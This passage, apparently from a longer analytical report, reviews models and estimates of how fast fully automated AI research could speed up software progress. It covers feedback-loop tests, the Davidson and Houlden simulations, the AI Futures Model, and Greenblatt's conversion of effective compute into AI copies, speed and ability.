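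That finding depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every task that takes a skilled person up to a certain time, called the time horizon, and no task that takes longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But a short task that needs unusual judgement, such as deciding which of two research directions to abandon, could stay with people much longer than its length suggests.

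### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

AI companies already use AI in research that people still direct, so it would be useful to know whether the feedback loop from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself before that research is fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

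Their test uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the pace of research directly, by making the next discovery harder or easier, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI researchers. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of improvement by more than 1% through both routes together. Under some simplifying assumptions, the condition becomes:

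r × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of capabilities to software efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

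They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by slightly less than half.

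The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. Both suggest that the loop was weaker than 9% implies. But an average over 16 points can obscure a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of those four points would have added 19%.

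The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still tripled, that would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold from the 9% they calculate to 7%. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The test gives a rough threshold, but the data are too poor to show with confidence which side of it the companies are on.

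The calculation also leaves out improvements in research taste. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, adds taste as a second way for AI to speed up research, because better choices produce more progress from the same experimental compute. Compute for experiments could become a bottleneck, although Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results from two versions of their model.

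An acceleration that passes the test may still be brief. AI might greatly improve some parts of training and barely affect others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". For example, if total training compute is the sum of what two necessary processes use, and AI improves only the one that uses 90% of it, efficiency can rise at most tenfold. A thousandfold gain would require AI to improve processes that use at least 99.9% of the compute, and a 10^10-fold gain would require it to improve processes that use practically all of it.

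Some components also have low ceilings. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, its efficiency can at most double. A July 2026 note for METR, which shares two authors with the paper, goes through several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot exclude a long, rapid acceleration.

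### Chips and the wider economy

Software and hardware progress together might sustain an acceleration even if software alone cannot. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Advances in one sector can speed up research in another, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

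Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition mathematically, using a matrix that covers everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency, chips and data. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% increase in one of these speeds up growth in another. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8%, and that a 1% improvement in chips does the same for chip research. Growth in each sector would slow on its own. If a 1% improvement in either sector also speeds up research in the other by 0.3%, then research in each gets 1.1% faster when both improve by 1%, and growth accelerates. With a spillover of 0.1%, research would get only 0.9% faster, and growth would slow.

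For growth to be explosive, the spillovers have to run in both directions. If each of two sectors would slow down alone, the product of their spillovers must exceed the product of their shortfalls from 1. In the example, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If better software did nothing for chip research, the product of the spillovers would be zero, and growth could not be explosive however much better chips helped software research. Automation strengthens the spillovers from software by letting AI systems do research in other sectors.

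In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances fast enough. The simulation supports the idea of an eventual explosion, but six years is much longer than the claimed one year.

Chip loops are slow because even if AI designs better chips for existing factories, someone still has to manufacture, install and connect them. AI could also develop new manufacturing methods, but that takes longer. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades. The rising cost of progress in chips also counts against Solomonoff's assumption that faster researchers alone would keep halving the doubling time.

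A company can also get more computing power without any advance in chip technology. Better AI systems bring in revenue or attract investors, and the company can use the money to buy more chips, which help train better systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop is already running inside AI companies, and that in principle it could sustain an acceleration with no improvement in algorithms. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

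At that rate, hardware would supply about half an order of magnitude during a one-year explosion. Software would have to supply a factor of about 300 to reach 10^3, or three billion to reach 10^10. If chip growth somehow ran at three times its recent pace, hardware would contribute a factor of 36, which would help a lot towards 10^3 but only a little towards 10^10. The hardware loops matter more over several years, because they could restart a software explosion that had stalled for lack of compute.

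Local opposition could slow that expansion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers or officials cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026. They also note that companies may eventually struggle to pay for more computing power if the wider economy grows too slowly.

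## Simulations of the year after full automation

Estimating the scaleup from the growth equation requires numbers for how fast software improves just after full automation, how steeply returns diminish, and how much improvement is possible. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated these for Forethought in August 2025. They gave about a 60% probability that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% probability that it would fit more than ten. At tenfold growth a year, three and ten years of progress are 10^3 and 10^10, the two ends of the claimed range.

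The model adds compute for experiments to the growth equation. Research input is L^α C^(1−α), where L is AI labour, C is compute for experiments and α is the weight of labour. Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5, hold C fixed and let L grow in proportion to software. The effective λ is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2.

The formula puts no limit on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments are a stricter bottleneck than the formula assumes, the simulated explosion is too fast.

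### The initial speed-up

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 AI systems per researcher, each as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then collect estimates of how much faster software would improve than it did between 2020 and 2024.

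In one survey, five AI researchers were asked directly how much AI progress as a whole would speed up, and they gave factors between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software, because they credit software with half of all progress. The surveyed researchers were more optimistic when they estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and those answers imply a factor of 28. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion, researchers instead guessed that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower. With some further assumptions, this implies a speed-up of 21.

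Under the model's formula, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making each one 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Speeding up researchers helps more than adding them because added researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median speed-up of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements. Their distribution is log-uniform from 2 to 32, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

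### The value of r

The estimate of r starts at 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for past research on computer vision, and goes through five adjustments:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them
- up to 4, to include improvements that developers make after pretraining
- down to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing
- down to 1.7, because past researchers could pick off easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware
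- down to 1.2, because software will be closer to its limits by the time AI research is automated

The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections cancel out. Without the first adjustment, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the beginning. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of a factor of three either way, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

### The distance to effective limits

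To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years. They suppose that training the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, so a person would learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as that system. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen the estimate from four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six.

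Software could also learn more efficiently than people do. The table lists the gains they consider possible.

| Improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000× |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Better material | 3 to 300× |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100× |
| The best of human variation combined | 3 to 10× |
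| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10× |

The top row has the most support, and most of the other rows are guesses. According to one scaling rule, language models should be trained on about 20 data points per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, so by that rule it is severely undertrained. The possible gain calculated from this rule is about 4.5 orders of magnitude, though nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

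Multiplying the low figures gives nearly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the high estimate to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Gains this large would be new for AI software. The biggest well-documented improvement that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, over three years. That figure measures the fall in compute needed to reproduce an old result, whereas the limits concern how good a system developers can build with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson has since accepted that the historical comparison is weaker evidence against a distant limit than he had thought.

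### From one run to a probability

The model subtracts a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its effective limits. r is half its starting value when software is halfway to the limits in orders of magnitude. In reality, r could fall much more steeply, or hold steady until software is almost at the limits.

With every input at its central value, software gains its first order of magnitude in 2.7 months and its second in 2.3. By then r has fallen just below 1. The third order of magnitude takes 2.3 months, the fourth 2.9, the fifth 4.8 and the sixth 11. Effective compute passes 10^3 times its starting level after a little more than seven months and reaches about 25,000 times after a year. Reaching 10^10 would take more than a million years, even though the limit in this run is 10^11, because r falls so low before then.

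Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats this calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. 57% of runs contain a twelve-month period with at least three years of progress, and 18% contain one with at least ten. For four-month periods, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden think at most one significant figure of these results should be taken seriously.

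Software has recently improved by half an order of magnitude a year, so software progress alone would have to average six times that pace to gain 10^3 in one year, and twenty times to gain 10^10. Of the initial speed-ups drawn from the assumed range, 60% are at least sixfold and 17% are at least twentyfold. The final probability of reaching 10^3 is almost the 60% that the initial speed-up alone would give, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

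The similar match for 10^10 is a coincidence. In 40% of draws, the limits are less than ten orders of magnitude away, which rules out 10^10 at any pace. If software kept improving at its initial pace until it reached the limits, about 10% of runs would reach 10^10 in a year. Acceleration raises this to 18%, and two thirds of those runs get there within four months. Reaching 10^10 in four months requires an average pace 60 times the recent one, almost twice the highest initial speed-up in the model.

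### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how much software improves in the first year when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Orders of magnitude gained in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 |
| Orders of magnitude to effective limits | 6 to 16 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
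| αλ, with r unchanged | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.6 |

A thousandfold gain doesn't require acceleration. With the central speed-up of 8, software would gain 10^3 in slightly less than a year even if r started at exactly 1 and then fell. The limits are at least six orders of magnitude away, so they don't rule out this gain. The case for 10^3 depends mainly on whether automated researchers would make software progress at least six times as fast. Most of the estimates that Davidson and Houlden collected are higher, but these are largely researchers' guesses about conditions nobody has experienced.

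If r starts at 2.4 instead of 1.2 and the other inputs stay at their central values, software improves by a factor of more than 10^10 in less than six months. At the fastest point in that run, software doubles about every five hours. Raising only the initial speed-up does not produce a 10^10 improvement, even at its highest value.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which a company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, halving their length each time the pace of progress doubles. The results barely changed: 57% of simulations reached three years of progress in one year, and 19% reached ten. But this version has no minimum length for training runs, and a minimum would mainly affect the simulations that reach 10^10.

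Another version of the simulation starts before full automation and lets the speed-up build over five years. This version gives a higher probability, 32%, of ten years of progress in one year, mostly because it starts with software further from its limits and a median r of 1.7. Davidson has said that a gradual start makes the explosion slower if the inputs are unchanged.

The upper end of the range, 10^10, depends heavily on the guess about limits, much more than 10^3 does. After a reader questioned the cut from 14 orders of magnitude to ten, Davidson reran the simulation with 16 orders of magnitude, which moved the most distant limit from 16 to 22. The probability of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the probability of more than ten years rose by roughly ten percentage points from a baseline of about 15%. The limits also affect r, through the last of its five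 adjustments and through the rate at which r falls.

### Guesses in a formal model

Some readers objected that the mathematics makes these guesses seem more authoritative than they are. One asked why better training material should improve efficiency by at most 300 times, rather than 3,000 or three million, when known physical limits would allow much more. The same critic thought a long paper with growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation would lead casual readers to overestimate the evidence for the forecast.

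Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He added that writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see how the results differ. But he agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain, then had others review the numbers. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and promised to add more caveats.

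The criticism applies more to the probabilities than to the model. An explicit calculation is the only practical way to find out that 10^3 is possible without acceleration and that 10^10 is not. But the 18% is the share of a set of guesses that lead to a certain result, not a measured frequency, and it moves by ten points when one of the guesses changes.

Davidson also called the lack of careful thought about data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, and said that most other work on the intelligence explosion shares it. The simulation treats data as part of software and assumes that it improves along with everything else. Much past progress came from training on existing text, such as books and the internet, but automated researchers would have to produce new training material themselves, for example by building practice environments or recording good solutions to hard tasks.

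### Higher and lower estimates

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that automated research could produce five or more orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Five orders of magnitude would take a decade at half an order of magnitude a year, so achieving them in one year requires a tenfold speed-up that lasts the whole year. In Davidson and Houlden's central run, progress starts at eight times the recent pace, peaks at nearly eleven times and falls to about five times by the end of the year. The total is 4.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25,000-fold, which is a quarter of Aschenbrenner's minimum of 100,000-fold.

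*AI 2027* predicts faster progress. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, its median forecast amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, which is close to the top of the claimed range. They give about a 20% probability to anything faster. They also cite the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two schools of thought, with *AI 2027* as an example of the faster one and GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, as an example of the slower one. People in the slower school, many of them economists, expect chips and robots to drive an acceleration over 5 to 20 years, with little contribution from software feedback. This could eventually bring as much growth, but not in one year.

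### A model based on research taste

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since built the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI systems take over all coding. In the second, they improve at research taste until they match the best human researcher. In the third, human researchers are obsolete, and AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

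Extra coding labour helps less and less in this model, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. A fast explosion therefore usually requires taste to improve quickly enough to sustain the acceleration alone, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". If doubling effective compute doubles the value of each experiment m times, the condition is:

m > β

This is the condition λ > β from the growth equation, with better choice of experiments in place of a larger workforce.

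With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect acceleration at the start in about 60% of cases. They estimate the strength of the loop from the amount of research that past efficiency gains required, while the AI Futures Project uses data on how quickly AI systems have moved from weak to strong human performance on a variety of measures.

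The new model still gives a 38% probability to a takeoff at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027*, about twice Davidson and Houlden's figure. This is probably partly because it simulates continued hardware growth. The comparison is loose, because the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not how much effective compute will grow. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows full automation of coding within a year. Lifland raises this to 30% on his own judgement, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production.

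The model has many more inputs than Davidson and Houlden's, and some of them are just as hard to estimate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for depending heavily on one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow super-exponentially. Changing it can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast automated coding to address this weakness, one based on programmers' productivity and one based on company revenue.

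The August version also explicitly simulates the training of the leading model, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Shortening training runs had made almost no difference in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, so the effect of training time depends heavily on how it is modelled.

Within three months, METR's findings at Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to infer that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which brought their forecast for full automation of AI research forward to 2027. This is a reasonable stopgap, but when so few simulations fit the evidence, the model's structure may be wrong as well as its inputs. They were still looking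 for the cause of the mismatch when they published.

Earlier automation also tends to come with a faster explosion in this model, since some of the same inputs control both. In the 2025 version, 17% of all simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of those that automated coding in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, is not sure this link is real. He suspects that a later explosion could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated much more compute by then.

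*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the latest use of the model, from December 2026, estimates the effect of making companies wait before using each improved AI system for research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. By contrast, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The pace of progress in this model therefore depends much more on how soon each improvement is used in research than on when any single training run begins.

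## What a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scaleup would mean in working AI systems

Simulations of an intelligence explosion give their results in orders of magnitude or years of progress, and comparing past AI systems gives a rough sense of what those units mean. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt compared a little over three years of progress to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and about five years to the step from GPT-3 to Mythos 5. At tenfold growth a year, the step from GPT-4 is a scaleup of roughly 10^3. A scaleup of 10^10 would be ten years of progress at that rate, which is longer than the time between the invention of the transformer and Mythos 5.

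In a software explosion, a company would have to take such a step with little or no extra hardware. Greenblatt estimates that Mythos 5 took somewhat more than 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, so the equivalent would have been for OpenAI to train Mythos 5 on GPT-3's compute. Nobody can do that even now, and he thinks today's methods would only train a model moderately better than GPT-4 with that much compute. More than six years of software progress alone would therefore have achieved roughly what software and hardware growth together achieved in about three.

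### Copies, speed and ability

A company can use better software to run more copies of a model, to make each copy think faster, or to train a more capable model. Extra copies help most when the work divides into separate pieces, and speed helps when each step depends on the last. Neither helps much with a problem that is too hard for the model.

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, guesses that after full automation, each tenfold gain in effective compute could triple the number of AI copies, make each one think 1.25 times as fast, and raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation here is the spread in ability among people in the same profession. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median is in the top 16%, and the best person is about five standard deviations above it.

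He expects a company to gain on all three at once, because some discoveries make a model cheaper or faster to run without making a better one possible. Putting all the effort into ability would raise the 1.2 only to about 1.3 or 1.4. Smaller models also train faster, so the company could fit more generations into the year.

Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies, each about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. He gets the 50 by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for handing easy parts to cheaper models. The product is 60, which he rounds down. The table applies his exchange rate to gains of different sizes.

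| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Copies × speed | Gain in ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50× | 1 million | 0 |
| 10^3 | 540,000 | 98× | 53 million | 3.6 |
| 10^6 | 15 million | 190× | 2.8 billion | 7.2 |
| 10^10 | 1.2 billion | 470× | 550 billion | 12 |

Greenblatt works out only the millionfold case, which in 2025 was his median guess for the first year. He rounds the multipliers up to 1,000 times as many copies and four times the speed, for a total of four billion workers. He gives about even odds that these workers could transform technology within a year as much as an extreme form of atom-by-atom manufacturing would.

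Davidson and Houlden apply the same rounded multipliers to their own starting point of 30,000 expert-level AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people. A millionfold gain would turn these into 30 million systems that think 120 times as fast as people. Each would be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a median one.

Total labour in their example rises 4,000-fold, far less than the millionfold gain in effective compute, because much of the gain goes into ability. That could weaken the feedback loop. On Greenblatt's exchange rate, copies and speed together add only 49% to labour each time efficiency doubles, less than the 65% needed for acceleration with the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use. To make up the difference, each extra 1.2 standard deviations of ability would need to make a researcher at least 40% more productive. That seems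 a modest requirement if, as Greenblatt believes, the best scientists at an AI company are already much more productive than the median one.

### Where the ability figure comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people take. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, and he estimates it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the one before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming, with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning at each step.

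One reader of the post ran a similar check on a virology test that ranks models against human experts. Between mid-2023 and April 2025, the best score rose from the 43rd percentile to the 94th, or about 0.9 standard deviations a year. Assuming tenfold growth a year, this rate is close to Greenblatt's figure.

All of these models were within the human range, and the conversion is meant for systems that start near the top of it. For evidence from beyond that range, Greenblatt uses analogies. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold gain, and the training curve of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. He gives these analogies less weight than the language models, but they raise his estimate.

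Go is also a rare case where AI has gone far past people. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program that anyone could build today would have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. He expects it would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because each game has a clear winner and a program can play itself millions of times.

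Greenblatt calls the exercise speculative and says his figure of 1.2 has "huge error bars". He also considers a different rule, in which each tenfold gain moves a system 20 times higher in the ranking of a profession, for example from 1,000th place to 50th. Under this rule, a system after a millionfold gain would match the best person from a million Earths, about 7 standard deviations above the median. The first rule gives 11 standard deviations, which is beyond the 7 to 9 where he thinks human variation ends. The two rules agree fairly well within the human range, so exam results can't show which to use above it.

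The conversion mostly leaves out the possibility that the methods adding the most ability also make a model much more expensive to run. Greenblatt also warns that extra ability may be worth little in some fields, where someone six standard deviations more able than the best human might not do the job much better.

### Counting researchers in tokens

The size of the automated workforce also depends on how many researchers a company could run before any scaleup. Chan and colleagues estimate this from tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. The division is:

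10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

They then allow for the figure for tokens per researcher-day being ten times too high or too low. At 5 × 10^6 tokens the estimate is 2 million researchers, and at 5 × 10^4 it is 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do. Its 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, largely because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would imply 80 million workers. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain and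 gives about 100,000 workers.

Even the lowest of these figures is about ten times Epoch AI's rough count of employees at the leading AI companies, so automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce even if these figures are much too high. This conclusion assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that the company will use all of this compute for research, although much of it now serves customers.

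Actual use is much lower. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce more or less than a person does in a day. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

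After full automation, cheaper models would enlarge the workforce, but estimates of how fast they get cheaper vary widely. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that excludes hardware gains and implies that the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. A hundredfold increase in the workforce would take about four years at that rate and about eight months at 900-fold a year.

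### Why the conversion may fail

Most estimates of software progress measure gains in training efficiency, which may not increase the number of automated researchers proportionally. Under the usual rule for training language models, a developer with ten times the compute trains a model about three times as large on about three times as much data. If better software has the reverse effect, a developer who can reach the old level of ability with a tenth of the training compute would do so with a model about a third of the size, and the same chips could run three times as many copies. On this assumption, a thousandfold gain in training efficiency produces only about 30 times as many researchers of the same ability. Some of the measured gain may also depend on growing hardware, because certain algorithms help only at large scale.

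Adding up researchers causes another problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that in the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is as implausible as it sounds, four billion "workers" could achieve much less than we would expect from their number.

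Running current models 100 times faster would bring them to the limit of their understanding sooner, but would not raise that limit. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models can learn a large, unfamiliar code base in under an hour about as well as a person might in a few weeks. Their understanding then levels off, well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years.

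These difficulties arise because there is no agreed scale for ability. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved by a roughly constant number of Elo points a year, which is linear progress when measured in Elo. But every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Both descriptions are correct, and for general intelligence, researchers don't even agree on what to measure.

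Ord also argues that a system with unlimited effective compute might still be worse than people at some things. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other tasks. Dwarkesh Patel pressed Greenblatt on this point, arguing that an AI company can build thousands of small practice problems in AI research but can't easily build one for running a business or negotiating a trade deal over many months. Greenblatt replied that models have improved a lot since GPT-4 even in areas that are hard to check, and that varied training should teach them to learn quickly on the job. He added that systems that were very good only at research and engineering, including chips and robots, could still transform the world.

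### Three orders of magnitude and ten

Errors in the exchange rate compound with each order of magnitude. If a tenfold gain doubles the number of copies instead of tripling it, a 10^3 gain brings 8 times as many copies instead of 27, and a 10^10 gain brings about 1,000 times as many instead of 59,000. If each order of magnitude adds 0.5 to 2 standard deviations of ability, 10^3 adds 1.5 to 6 and 10^10 adds 5 to 20.

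Differences between people help interpret the range for 10^3. The best person in a large field is about five standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt's systems start 0.5 to 1 standard deviations below the best human, so even the low figure would put them slightly above that person. They would also far outnumber human AI researchers. This suggests that a 10^3 gain after full automation would produce a very large workforce of systems better than any human at AI research, and probably at other technical work where results are easy to check. How far this would extend to politics or business is much less certain.

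There is no comparable reference point for 10^10. AI may have gained about that much since the mid-2010s, but it started from systems that could not hold a conversation, so that progress is a poor guide to what the same gain would do for a system that is already an expert. Exams cannot measure a lead of 12 standard deviations over the people who write them, and some estimates of the effective limits imply that software could not improve that much. A company would pass 10^3 on the way to 10^10, so the larger gain should matter at least as much, but the conversion does not reliably show how much more.

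## What past data say about research returns and compute

Whether a fixed stock of chips could support a scaleup of this size depends largely on two numbers. One is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The other measures how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Researchers have tried to estimate both from the history of AI, but the record is short and they have to use rough proxies for the key quantities.

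### Ideas getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and found that maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that progress in traditional industries would slow if research effort stopped growing.

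AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers can make each of these improvements only once.

Diminishing returns are therefore normal, but that does not determine r for AI software. Bloom and colleagues measured research spending in dollars, which covers equipment as well as people. In a software explosion, only the labour would grow. Chan and colleagues note that this makes the relevant r lower than an r calculated from all inputs, so the high figures for computer chips are a poor guide to AI.

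### From growth rates to r

Suppose efficiency in a field triples every year while research effort doubles. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort, is about 1.6. This shortcut works only if progress has been steady, because the growth in effort is then just offsetting the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured effort with counts drawn from published papers in each field, and efficiency with other researchers' estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had earlier estimated r for chess programs.

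| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The ranges are 90% intervals for the first three fields and a 95% interval for chess. Taken at face value, the estimates make acceleration more likely than not in all three branches of AI. But only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above 1. Chess has the lowest estimate. It also has the best data on results, because the programs' Elo ratings give a record over time and not just an average growth rate.

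The language-model figure also depends on how one measures research effort. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on staff and compute at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, research effort grew slightly more than threefold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is just under 1, roughly half the estimate based on published papers.

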